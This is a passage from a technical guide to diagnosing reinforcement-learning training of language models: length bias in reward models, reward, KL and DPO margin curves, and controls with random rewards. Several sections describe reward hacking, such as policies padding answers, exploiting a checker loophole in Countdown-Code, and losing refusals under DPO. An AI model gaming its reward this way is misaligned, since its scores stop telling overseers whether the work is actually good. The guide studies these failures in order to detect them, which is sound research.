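The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks because the lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so few bins held enough responses from both policies. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as high, which kept the WebGPT responses at about 120 tokens. The non-length share was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's higher share can be explained by the sampler's limit of 256 tokens. Its responses averaged 257 tokens, so nearly all of them reached the limit, and the policy had little room to gain reward through length.

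In another experiment, they dropped the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length $L$:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An automated panel of judges built on OpenAI models preferred the length-trained policy's responses to the starting model's in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Even if the judges favour long answers, that cannot fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, although those responses averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained policy's averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive filler, so the policy reached the target length by adding description. Without the penalty, the length reward did worse on WebGPT and RLCD.

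They also tried to stop the growth. One method changed the reward to

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

with $N$ near the starting policy's average length and $\sigma$ a running standard deviation of the rewards, so a response twice as long as $N$ lost one standard deviation. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward then failed to rise during training. On RLCD the responses averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but the judges preferred them to those of ordinary PPO in only 44% of comparisons. The other method dropped responses more than 24 tokens above the starting average and put random ones from the batch in their place. It worked only on WebGPT, where the average fell from 230 to 127 tokens and the judges were almost evenly split, with 48% for the shorter responses. In both successful runs, the responses were still longer than before training.

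The reward models were the main cause. Their scores had an average within-prompt correlation with length of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The comparisons used to train them favoured longer responses much less strongly. Always choosing the longer response agrees with the labels in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs, respectively. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward models' confidence stayed low on most of them. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response.

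Balancing the data so that the preferred response was shorter as often as it was longer reduced the correlation between reward and length to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack, but only to 0.62 on RLCD. It also reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy to 53%, barely better than chance. On Stack, however, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and the judges preferred its responses to those of ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. PPO can therefore improve responses without lengthening them if the reward model rewards something other than length.

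### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since curated their comparisons to remove the preference for long responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined four reward models trained on such comparisons and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. They measured the pooled rank correlation on RewardBench 2. For the within-prompt correlation, they took prompts from AlpacaEval and had a small Llama model write 64 responses to each.

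They also ran a controlled test on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model unaffected by verbosity should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

| Reward model | Pooled rank correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Prefers concise correct answer | Prefers verbose correct answer |
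|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 50% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | 79% | 68% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 81% | 56% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 85% | 71% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 75% | 68% |

The DeBERTa model has the classic length bias. It cannot distinguish correct from incorrect answers at ordinary lengths, but it gives verbose answers higher scores. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and their accuracy falls by 7 to 25 percentage points when the correct answer is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to over-correction in the training data. All four still have positive pooled correlations between reward and length, so a developer who saw only the pooled plot for AllenAI-Llama-8B might add a length penalty, which would worsen its errors on long correct answers.

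The over-correction seems to affect unusually long answers more than ordinary ones. When the small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the within-prompt correlations between reward and length were between −0.03 and 0.03 for all four newer models. The verbose rewrites were nearly three times as long as the concise answers, and the rewriting may have made some of them worse in ways other than length.

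Corrections based on pooled data have the same weakness as the pooled plot. Fein and colleagues tested an existing method that estimates the overall effect of length and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. They had more success when they found the direction in the reward model's internal state that separates verbose from concise answers and removed it, which lowered the within-prompt correlation to 0.04.

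Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) report a milder case in *PiKa*. They used Skywork-Llama-8B to choose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The pooled correlation between reward and length was 0.31. The highest-scoring responses were on average 7.5% longer than the lowest-scoring ones, and the longest of the five won for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% if length had no effect. They conclude that length was not the dominant factor. That conclusion is fair for a single choice among five, but reinforcement learning repeats the selection at every update, so even a weak preference could add up over a run.

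### Mean length over training

A plot of mean response length against training steps complements the scatter plot. It should also show the truncation rate, which is the share of responses that reach the length limit without an end-of-text token. Once many responses hit the limit, the mean can hardly rise, even if the policy would otherwise write longer responses.

If length and reward rise together, the scatter plot can show how much of the gain remains within length bins. Falling length is no more reliable as a sign of improvement. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a reward based only on shorter length, without using human preferences or correct answers. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B initially had 98% of its responses truncated and an accuracy of 1%. At its best checkpoint,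 mean length had fallen from 4,092 to 3,073 tokens and truncation to 47%, while accuracy had risen to 43%. Much of this improvement probably came from finishing more answers within the limit. Accuracy collapsed with further training.

A run with a smaller model and a limit of about 16,000 tokens shows the whole course:

| Step | Mean length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,310 | 25% |
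| 65 | 8,015 | 26% |
| 80 | 6,409 | 21% |
| 90 | 954 | 8% |
| 125 | 0 | 0% |

The reward improved almost throughout because it favoured short responses, and an empty response is the shortest possible. Up to step 65, the shorter answers did not reduce accuracy, and the length curve alone does not show when they began to. Zhang and colleagues also did a control run in which they randomly shuffled the rewards among the responses in each batch. Accuracy again rose briefly before collapsing, so the reward for short answers may not explain all of the early gains.

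### Length growth from averaging the loss

Responses can grow even if the reward takes no account of length, because of how the trainer averages the loss over tokens. Standard GRPO averages within each response first and then across the group. DAPO, a later variant, averages over all the group's tokens at once. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) writes out both objectives. Leaving out the clipping, the weight on each token of response $i$ is

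$$w_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{A_i}{G\,|y_i|}, \qquad w_i^{\mathrm{DAPO}} = \frac{A_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}|y_j|}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ and $G$ the number of responses in the group. Take two wrong answers with an advantage of −1, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Under GRPO, each token of the long answer receives a tenth of the penalty on each token of the short one, so training discourages long wrong answers less. Among correct answers, the short ones get the stronger push per token. As *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the net effect depends on accuracy: when most answers are wrong, responses tend to grow, and when most are right, they tend to shrink. It considers the effect small in ordinary GRPO, where the two pressures roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that uses one probability ratio for the whole response.

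The evidence comes from runs with automatic checkers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's averaging ended up with wrong answers much longer than its correct ones. *R²PO* (2026) found a smaller difference. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens while correct ones stayed at 212, on only 100 test questions. *RL in Name Only* (2025) used a simpler training method with the same scaling by length, and found that training on both correct and wrong answers gave longer responses than training on correct ones alone. It warns that people often mistake such growth for a sign that the model is learning to reason.

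Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, does not divide by response length or by the group's standard deviation. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), this reduces the bias but makes the gradients noisier.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, gives the opposite advice. It attributes length growth to averaging over all tokens and recommends averaging within each response first. Token averaging does give long responses more total influence, but this is correct for a policy gradient, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The guide also describes a penalty spread thinly over a long wrong answer, which happens under the averaging it recommends.

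To look for this cause, one can plot mean length separately for responses with positive and negative advantages. If the within-prompt correlation between length and reward is near zero and the low-scoring responses still grow fastest, the averaging is a likely cause, and a short run with the other formula can test this. Zhang and colleagues made this change in one of their runs. Accuracy rose from 2% to 39% but still fell to zero by step 180, so the averaging had not caused that collapse. The same arithmetic applies with a learned reward model, where responses that score below their group's average take the place of wrong answers.

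### When length is a fault

A correlation between reward and length is not necessarily an error, because people sometimes want fuller answers. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a method to remove the correlation in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, but they doubt that it should be zero. They note that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that some prompts require detail. Singhal and colleagues also accept that longer answers may be more informative, but they object that PPO improved little besides length.

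One common test measures a reward model's accuracy separately on pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues trained two reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, in which people chose the longer response in 58% of the test pairs. The model based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people in 81% of those pairs but in only 57% of the pairs where they chose the shorter response. For the model based on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%.

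Even a reward model that uses length sensibly would be more accurate on pairs where labellers chose the longer response than on pairs where they chose the shorter one. If labellers usually prefer the longer response and length were the only information available, the best strategy would be to pick the longer response every time, which would give 100% accuracy on the first group and 0% on the second. A fairer test is a calibration plot that bins the held-out pairs by their difference in length instead of their difference in score. If the reward model predicts that labellers will choose the longer response 75% of the time and they do so only 60% of the time, it overestimates their preference for length. If both figures are 75%, its predictions match that preference.

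The correction by Zhao and colleagues suggests that part of the correlation was excess. It changed the Qwen-based model's two accuracies to 74% and 66%, with almost no loss in overall accuracy. When the corrected model picked the best of eight responses, its choices averaged 125 tokens instead of 148, and their length-adjusted win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 68% to 73%.

Calibration cannot show whether labellers valued the extra information or were just impressed by the length. Testing this requires changing the length while keeping the content the same. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define the ideal as counterfactual invariance, meaning that the score should stay the same when only the length changes. They note that such pairs are hard to make because a 100-token response rarely has a 50-token equivalent. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by using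 mathematics, where a rewrite can keep the same correct answer.

For open questions, a workable test would compare the original response with a padded version and a version with additional relevant facts. Reviewers would first confirm that the padding adds no information, and then other people would choose between the versions. If padding raises the score but people do not prefer the padded response, the problem is in the reward model. If only the additional facts raise the score, length is a proxy for content. If padding raises the score and people also prefer it, the problem is in the labels, and more comparisons of the same kind would not fix it.

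Instead of using edited responses, Wang and colleagues train the reward model so that its scores have similar distributions in every length bin. Under their causal assumptions, matching distributions are necessary but not sufficient for the model to be invariant to length. If the longer responses in the data are better on average, forcing the distributions to match could also remove that difference in quality from the scores.

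### Patterns a length plot can miss

A single correlation coefficient can't show whether the relationship between reward and length is curved. In the reward models that Zhao and colleagues examined, scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. The overall correlation is positive, but a policy that already writes 300 tokens would gain nothing from writing more, and a penalty proportional to length would penalise its responses too heavily. If scores rise and then fall by the same amount, the correlation can even be zero. The line of bin averages shows both shapes if each bin holds enough responses.

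Length can also be a proxy for another behaviour. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and found a within-prompt correlation of about −0.3 between reward and length. PPO with this model did not lengthen the responses, so a length curve would look healthy, but the outputs eventually became strange. Short responses to harmful requests are often just refusals, so a policy that learns to refuse everything could produce a flat or falling length curve.

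Lists and headings add tokens, so a reward model's preference for them can look like a preference for length. A preference for confident wording is harder to see on the plot because such wording adds almost no tokens. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to score a correct answer lower when it began with an admission of doubt.

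## Reward trajectories over training

Once policy training starts, most people watch the average reward at each step. At least four different quantities are called "average reward", and a rise means something different for each.

### Four quantities called reward

Von Csefalvay notes that TRL's PPO log lists the first two quantities in the table as "scores" and "RLHF reward". TRL's GRPO log has a single "reward", which excludes the KL penalty and so corresponds to PPO's "scores". The last two quantities need a judge outside the training loop.

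| Curve | How to compute it | What a rise establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Average output of the reward model used in training | The policy writes responses that this reward model scores higher |
| Penalised reward | Raw score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence | The gain in score exceeds the price of moving away from the reference |
| Second score | Average output of a reward model that training never used | The gain is not peculiar to the first reward model |
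| Gold reward | Human preference, or another trusted measure | The responses are better by that measure |

The raw score can rise while the penalised reward falls. Suppose the raw score rises from 0 to 2 while the divergence from the reference grows to 20 nats. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalised reward is then 1. If the raw score then rises to 3 while the divergence grows to 50 nats, the penalised reward drops to 0.5. PPO is supposed to maximise the penalised reward, so a long fall suggests a fault in the optimisation, such as updates that are too large.

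Comparing the reward curves with and without the KL penalty adds little when $\beta$ is very small. Bai and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$, and their KL divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually under 0.1 points and the two curves almost coincided.

Ranking runs by reward is also risky. When Zheng and colleagues tried several strengths of KL penalty, weaker penalties gave higher rewards and larger divergences, so choosing the run with the highest reward would have meant choosing the one with the weakest penalty.

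### Rising reward and falling quality

In the same 2023 experiments, Zheng and colleagues documented a failed PPO run in which the reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but the policy's win rate against its starting model fell. Neither people nor GPT-4 judged the higher-scoring responses to be better. The policy was a Chinese-language model with 7 billion parameters, and its prompts came from a set of 20,000 helpfulness queries and 8,000 harmlessness queries. It had settled on a few patterns that earned abnormally high scores, a failure the team calls pattern collapse.

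Several other curves moved with the failure. One was perplexity, which measures how predictable the policy finds its own text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. If the policy gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. The collapsed policy had a lower perplexity, as expected of a model that keeps repeating a familiar template. Its responses were uniformly longer, and its KL divergence from the starting model had grown from zero. The distribution of its scores had also developed a long tail.

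Zheng and colleagues recommend watching perplexity, length and divergence because they indicate stability better than reward or loss do. But they found these measures by comparing good and bad policies after the fact. Early in training, length and perplexity changed similarly under every variant of PPO they tried, including the stable ones. A change in these curves is therefore a reason to look at the outputs, but it doesn't prove that training has failed.

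A rising reward can also accompany a real improvement, as it did with PPO-max, so the reward curve alone would not have distinguished this run from the one that collapsed. PPO-max, the team's preferred variant, normalises and clips the rewards and adds a KL penalty, and it remained stable for 10,000 steps. In human comparisons on English harmlessness prompts, the trained policy beat its starting model in 62% of comparisons and lost in 5%. On helpfulness prompts, it won 44% and lost 30%.

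Verma (2026) reports a case with an automatic checker in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The case appears in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, cited earlier by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) goes further and argues that the reward and KL curves together give no signal of falling quality. "No signal" is a little strong, since the divergence did grow in the collapse run, but it also grows in successful runs, and neither curve has a threshold that marks where quality starts to fall. Finding that point takes a separate gold evaluation at several checkpoints. According to the paper, production teams often skip this evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

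### Checking with a second reward model

Bai and colleagues consider their human comparison of policy snapshots the most rigorous check, but it is slow and expensive, so they also tried a cheaper one. They split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against the first reward model and used the second to score the policy's responses throughout the run, much as a held-out set is used to check an ordinary classifier.

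They repeated this with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Checking models of all seven sizes then scored every policy.

The training and checking models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training model scored the policy higher on average than the checking model did. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter model.

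A gap between the two curves means that part of the gain comes from peculiarities of one half of the data. The policy is not necessarily getting worse, because the checking model's score may still be rising. The figure of 150,000 samples is specific to this setup, in which each reward model learned from only half of the comparisons. A reward model trained on all of them might have stayed reliable for longer.

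Agreement between the curves is weaker evidence than a gap because, as Bai and colleagues caution, the two reward models may share the same failures. For example, if both had learned the crowdworkers' preference for web links, whether or not the links worked, both curves would rise as the policy invented more links.

A checking model with a different base model and different labellers should share fewer errors with the training reward model. But the two models' scores will have different zeros and scales, so their curves need a common unit. One option is to subtract the starting policy's mean score under each model from that model's curve, then divide by the standard deviation of the starting policy's scores under the same model. Another is to plot the share of prompts on which each model scores the current policy's response above the starting policy's, which is less sensitive to a few extreme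 scores.

### The distribution behind the average

An average score of 1 can mean that every response scores 1, or that 95% of responses score 0.5 and the other 5% score 10.5. A histogram of scores at each checkpoint distinguishes these cases, if every checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts.

Zheng and colleagues drew such histograms for the collapse run, using prompts of the same format and origin as the training data. The distribution kept its shape during the stable period and developed its long tail after the collapse. They believe the reward attainable through training differs between prompts, so the best policy should appear before the collapse. A simpler plot adds the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles to the mean curve. If the mean rises and the median does not, a minority of responses accounts for the gain, and those are worth reading first.

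For GRPO, the spread of scores within each group matters as much as the average, because groups with identical scores give no signal. Suppose an automatic checker gives each response a 0 or a 1, and the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$. The chance that a group of $G$ responses carries no signal is

$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight, about 1% of groups carry no signal when the policy solves the prompt half of the time, 43% when it solves it 90% of the time and 66% when it solves it 95% of the time. The formula is symmetric, so the share is also 66% when the policy solves the prompt only 5% of the time. Learning can therefore stall when the reward curve is close to 0 or 1. For a reward stuck at zero, Verma advises checking the variance within groups, the code that extracts the answers and the reward for correct formatting.

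Learned reward models seldom give two different responses the same score, so the number of groups with tied scores can stay near zero even when the remaining score differences are noise. A histogram of the standard deviation of scores within each group is more useful. If most of these standard deviations are smaller than the score differences that the calibration plot can resolve, the policy is learning mainly from the reward model's errors.

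The spread that TRL logs for GRPO needs care. According to von Csefalvay, it describes either single groups or the whole batch, depending on a setting. The variance of a batch has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big)$$

The variance of rewards over a batch is the sum of the average variance among responses to the same prompt and the variance between the averages of different prompts. Only the variance among responses to the same prompt provides a learning signal for GRPO. If all responses to one prompt score 0 and all responses to another score 4, the standard deviation over the batch is 2, but neither group provides a signal.

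### Correlation between proxy and true reward

When it is practical to compute a trusted measure for every response, the trainer can log it alongside the proxy without using it in the updates. The gap between the two curves then shows whether reward hacking has begun. *Countdown-Code* (2026) does this with number puzzles and an automatic checker that has a loophole. Only two of the eight models trained with this flawed reward learned to exploit it. In a further experiment, the models were shown examples of the exploit before reinforcement learning. Their hacking rates started near zero, but most began to exploit the loophole within 100 steps, and two exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout.

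Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, condense the comparison into a rolling correlation:

$$C_t = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(y_s)\}_{s=t-W}^{t},\; \{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y_s)\}_{s=t-W}^{t}\big)$$

Here $y_s$ is the $s$-th response scored during training, $W$ is the window length and corr is Pearson's correlation coefficient. They suggest the value should be near 1 for a healthy reward and drift towards 0 or below when the policy exploits the proxy.

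There is a mathematical reason to watch this quantity. Take one prompt and suppose that training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The best policy under the penalised objective has this form, with $\eta = 1/\beta$. If $g$ is the gold reward, then

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}(r, g)$$

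with the average and the covariance taken over the current policy's responses. As long as the better-scoring responses also tend to be the better ones, further optimisation raises the gold reward. Once the covariance turns negative, further optimisation lowers it. Real updates follow this rule only roughly, because all prompts share the same weights.

Sahoo and Shenk tested their measure on a reward that used no human preferences. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question and rewarded only the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Over about 15,000 responses, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with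 a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, which may have cut off the final line with the answer.

The correlation, computed over windows of 128 responses, stayed near zero for the whole run and ended at −0.020. With that many responses, chance alone produces values of around 0.09 in either direction, so the final value is indistinguishable from zero, and Sahoo and Shenk do not read it as a negative relationship. A developer could have seen from the curve that the proxy was poor, but not when the policy stopped answering. The experiment used only one seed (the number that sets the random choices in a run).

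The formula is less useful when nearly all responses have the same true reward, as happened here once the policy stopped giving answers, because there is little variation left to correlate. The window also mixes responses to 16 different prompts, so the formula has the same weakness as the pooled correlation between reward and length. The derivation uses the covariance within prompts, so computing it for each group and averaging the results would be a better guide.

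The paper's second measure, the regret gap, subtracts the gain in true reward from the gain in proxy reward:

$$\mathrm{RG}_t = \big[\bar r_p(t) - \bar r_p(0)\big] - \alpha\,\big[\bar r_t(t) - \bar r_t(0)\big]$$

Here, $\bar r_p$ and $\bar r_t$ are the smoothed averages of the proxy and true rewards, and the constant $\alpha$ converts true reward into proxy units. Sahoo and Shenk estimate $\alpha$ from the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards still move together then. In this run, however, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, so the assumption failed within the calibration period. The final gap between the two rewards, in proxy units, was about 1.1.

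They also scored how lawyerly each response looked, as a warning sign. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and then hardly varied, because it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. A monitoring score that depends mainly on a feature the reward also favours will saturate along with the reward.

### Margins and probabilities in DPO

DPO does not sample responses during training, so its reward curves are computed from the preference pairs in the dataset. They show the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the margin (chosen minus rejected), and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

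Margin and accuracy can improve even while both responses become less likely, as in this invented pair with $\beta = 0.1$, where each implicit reward is a tenth of the change in log-probability:

| Response | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −50 | −1 |
| Rejected | −42 | −72 | −3 |

The margin has grown from 0 to 2 and the pair counts as correct, but the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. The loss does not prevent this because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

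Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement and cite six earlier papers that had observed it. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

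To find out where the preferred answer's lost probability goes, one experiment used three models on a task with one-word answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred word, each model was trained with DPO on a single prompt. The experiment measured the largest drop in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten runs.

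| Model | Preferred and rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

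When the two words had similar meanings, much of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Although the preferred responses included refusals, the model's refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Their explanation is that pushing down the rejected response also pushes down a chosen response that the model represents in a similar way. They measure the similarity with

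$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = \langle S_c, S_r \rangle - \lVert S_c \rVert^2$$

where $S_c$ and $S_r$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. A higher score means more similar responses and a larger expected drop for the chosen one. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the loss of refusals, and did so more effectively than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss.

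The limits of offline data, meaning recorded responses that did not come from the current policy, explain at most part of likelihood displacement. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, attributes the effect to these limits. But the analysis by Razin and colleagues also covers pairs sampled from the model itself, and their one-word experiments reproduced the effect with a single prompt.

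The problem also appears on held-out data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared log-probabilities on a test set before and after DPO and found that both chosen and rejected responses had become much less likely.

An average chosen reward below zero in the standard log is a warning sign. The implicit reward measures a change from the reference, so a negative average means that the chosen responses have, on average, become less likely than they were at the start. Von Csefalvay's guide mentions that the margin can grow because the chosen reward rises, the rejected reward falls, or both, but it omits the case in which both fall and the rejected one falls faster. The chosen reward and the margin also need separate plots. The guide's sample monitoring code puts them into a single list before computing a trend, so the result describes neither curve.

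To tell whether the displacement is benign, someone has to sample responses to the training prompts and read what the policy now writes instead of the chosen responses, because a negative chosen reward alone is not enough to determine this.

### Seeds, smoothing and small test sets

Even a gold evaluation can mislead if it is small. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with a new algorithm on summarisation and dialogue, using policies with about a billion parameters. The two algorithms had similar curves of penalised reward, but when GPT-4o mini compared their responses, it preferred the new algorithm's at every strength of KL penalty.

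This may be a real difference in quality that the reward curves did not show. But the judge compared responses to only 32 prompts per dataset, each in both orders. With 32 independent prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so two equally good algorithms could easily produce a result of 60 to 40. Brown and colleagues used the same 32 prompts at every penalty strength, so the repeated wins are less independent than they look. They acknowledge wide confidence intervals and too few repeated runs, and they attribute most of the differences in a related plot to noise.

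Verma describes an evaluation in which the ranking of the models changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. At accuracies near 50%, the difference in accuracy between two models has a standard error of about 12 percentage points when each is tested on 36 samples, and about 3 points with 500.

A score on a subset of a test can rest on even fewer questions. In the legal experiment, the trained model was right in 66% of the cases where it gave an answer, up from 56% before training, but it answered only about 35 of the 320 questions. On the smaller set of 84 held-out questions, it answered five and got one right. Sahoo and Shenk treat the 66% figure as weak evidence that the model had kept its ability and merely stopped answering most questions.

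The training reward is noisy. If a batch has 128 responses to different prompts and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the batch average has a standard error of 0.13, so a change of 0.2 from one step to the next could easily be noise. For the same batch size, sampling several responses per prompt makes the average noisier, because responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores. Evaluating on a fixed set of prompts removes the noise that comes from drawing new prompts for each batch.

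Smoothing makes a curve easier to read but changes when events appear on it. A common method keeps 99% of the previous smoothed value at each step and adds 1% of the new raw value. After a sudden drop, the smoothed curve takes about 70 steps to fall halfway. Gaussian smoothing averages over points on both sides, so the smoothed curve starts to fall before the drop happens. Plotting the raw values faintly behind the smoothed line avoids both errors.

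Only repeated runs show how much a result depends on the random seed. Plotting every seed as a thin line is better than plotting only the average, because the average of two runs that succeed and two that collapse can be a gentle rise that no run followed.

### Random rewards as a control

A rise in a benchmark score during training does not prove that the reward caused it. Shao and colleagues found that some language models improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated this with many repeated runs, measuring success by test accuracy rather than human preference.

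If GRPO rewards each response by coin toss, every response has an expected advantage of zero, and the reward carries no information about which answers are correct. But the tosses within a group usually differ, so each run still reinforces some responses and suppresses others by chance.

Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The earlier one came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one was trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, and the team then trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates.

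| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

In the second row, the average run gained 4.5 points and the best run gained 66.5. A paper that reported only the best run would have shown a large gain from a reward with no information in it. The table also shows that the effect of training depends heavily on the starting model, since both checkpoints received the same responses and rewards.

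The prompt also affects accuracy. In another test, the team replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens and trained a slightly later checkpoint, with 32 seeds per condition. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues conclude that training can bring out abilities the model already has but does not reliably use.

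Another proposed explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark's answers in pretraining, but this cannot account for all of the gains, because Mao and colleagues also found them on newly generated problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards combined with clipping mainly change the policy's entropy. It also notes that the baseline score of Qwen-Math, a model common in these studies, depends strongly on the prompt format. Some reported gains may therefore come only from the model adapting to an awkward format.

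A run with random rewards is a useful control. The simplest version keeps the real reward model but shuffles its scores among the responses to each prompt before computing the advantages. This preserves the scores' average and spread and removes only their connection to the responses. The prompts, learning rate and number of steps should match the real run. If the real run gains 15 points on a benchmark and the shuffled runs gain 13 on average, the content of the reward explains little of the improvement.

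The control needs several seeds, because chance variation in a single run could make a good reward look worthless or a poor one look effective. Scoring the control's responses with the original, unshuffled reward model is also useful. If that score rises too, part of the rise in the ordinary reward curve comes from the training procedure, such as a general shift towards the policy's most likely responses, rather than from how the reward model ranks responses.

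## What a KL curve measures

A KL curve measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. TRL's PPO log has two KL curves. "objective/kl" compares the policy with the reference policy, and "policy/approxkl_avg" compares successive policies.

After 500 batches, the first curve, which measures the policy's total movement, might be at 25 nats, and the second, which measures the size of one update, at 0.02. Someone who reads the first curve as update size will cut the learning rate even though the updates are already small. If they read the second as total movement, they will think the policy has hardly changed and may remove a penalty that the run needs.

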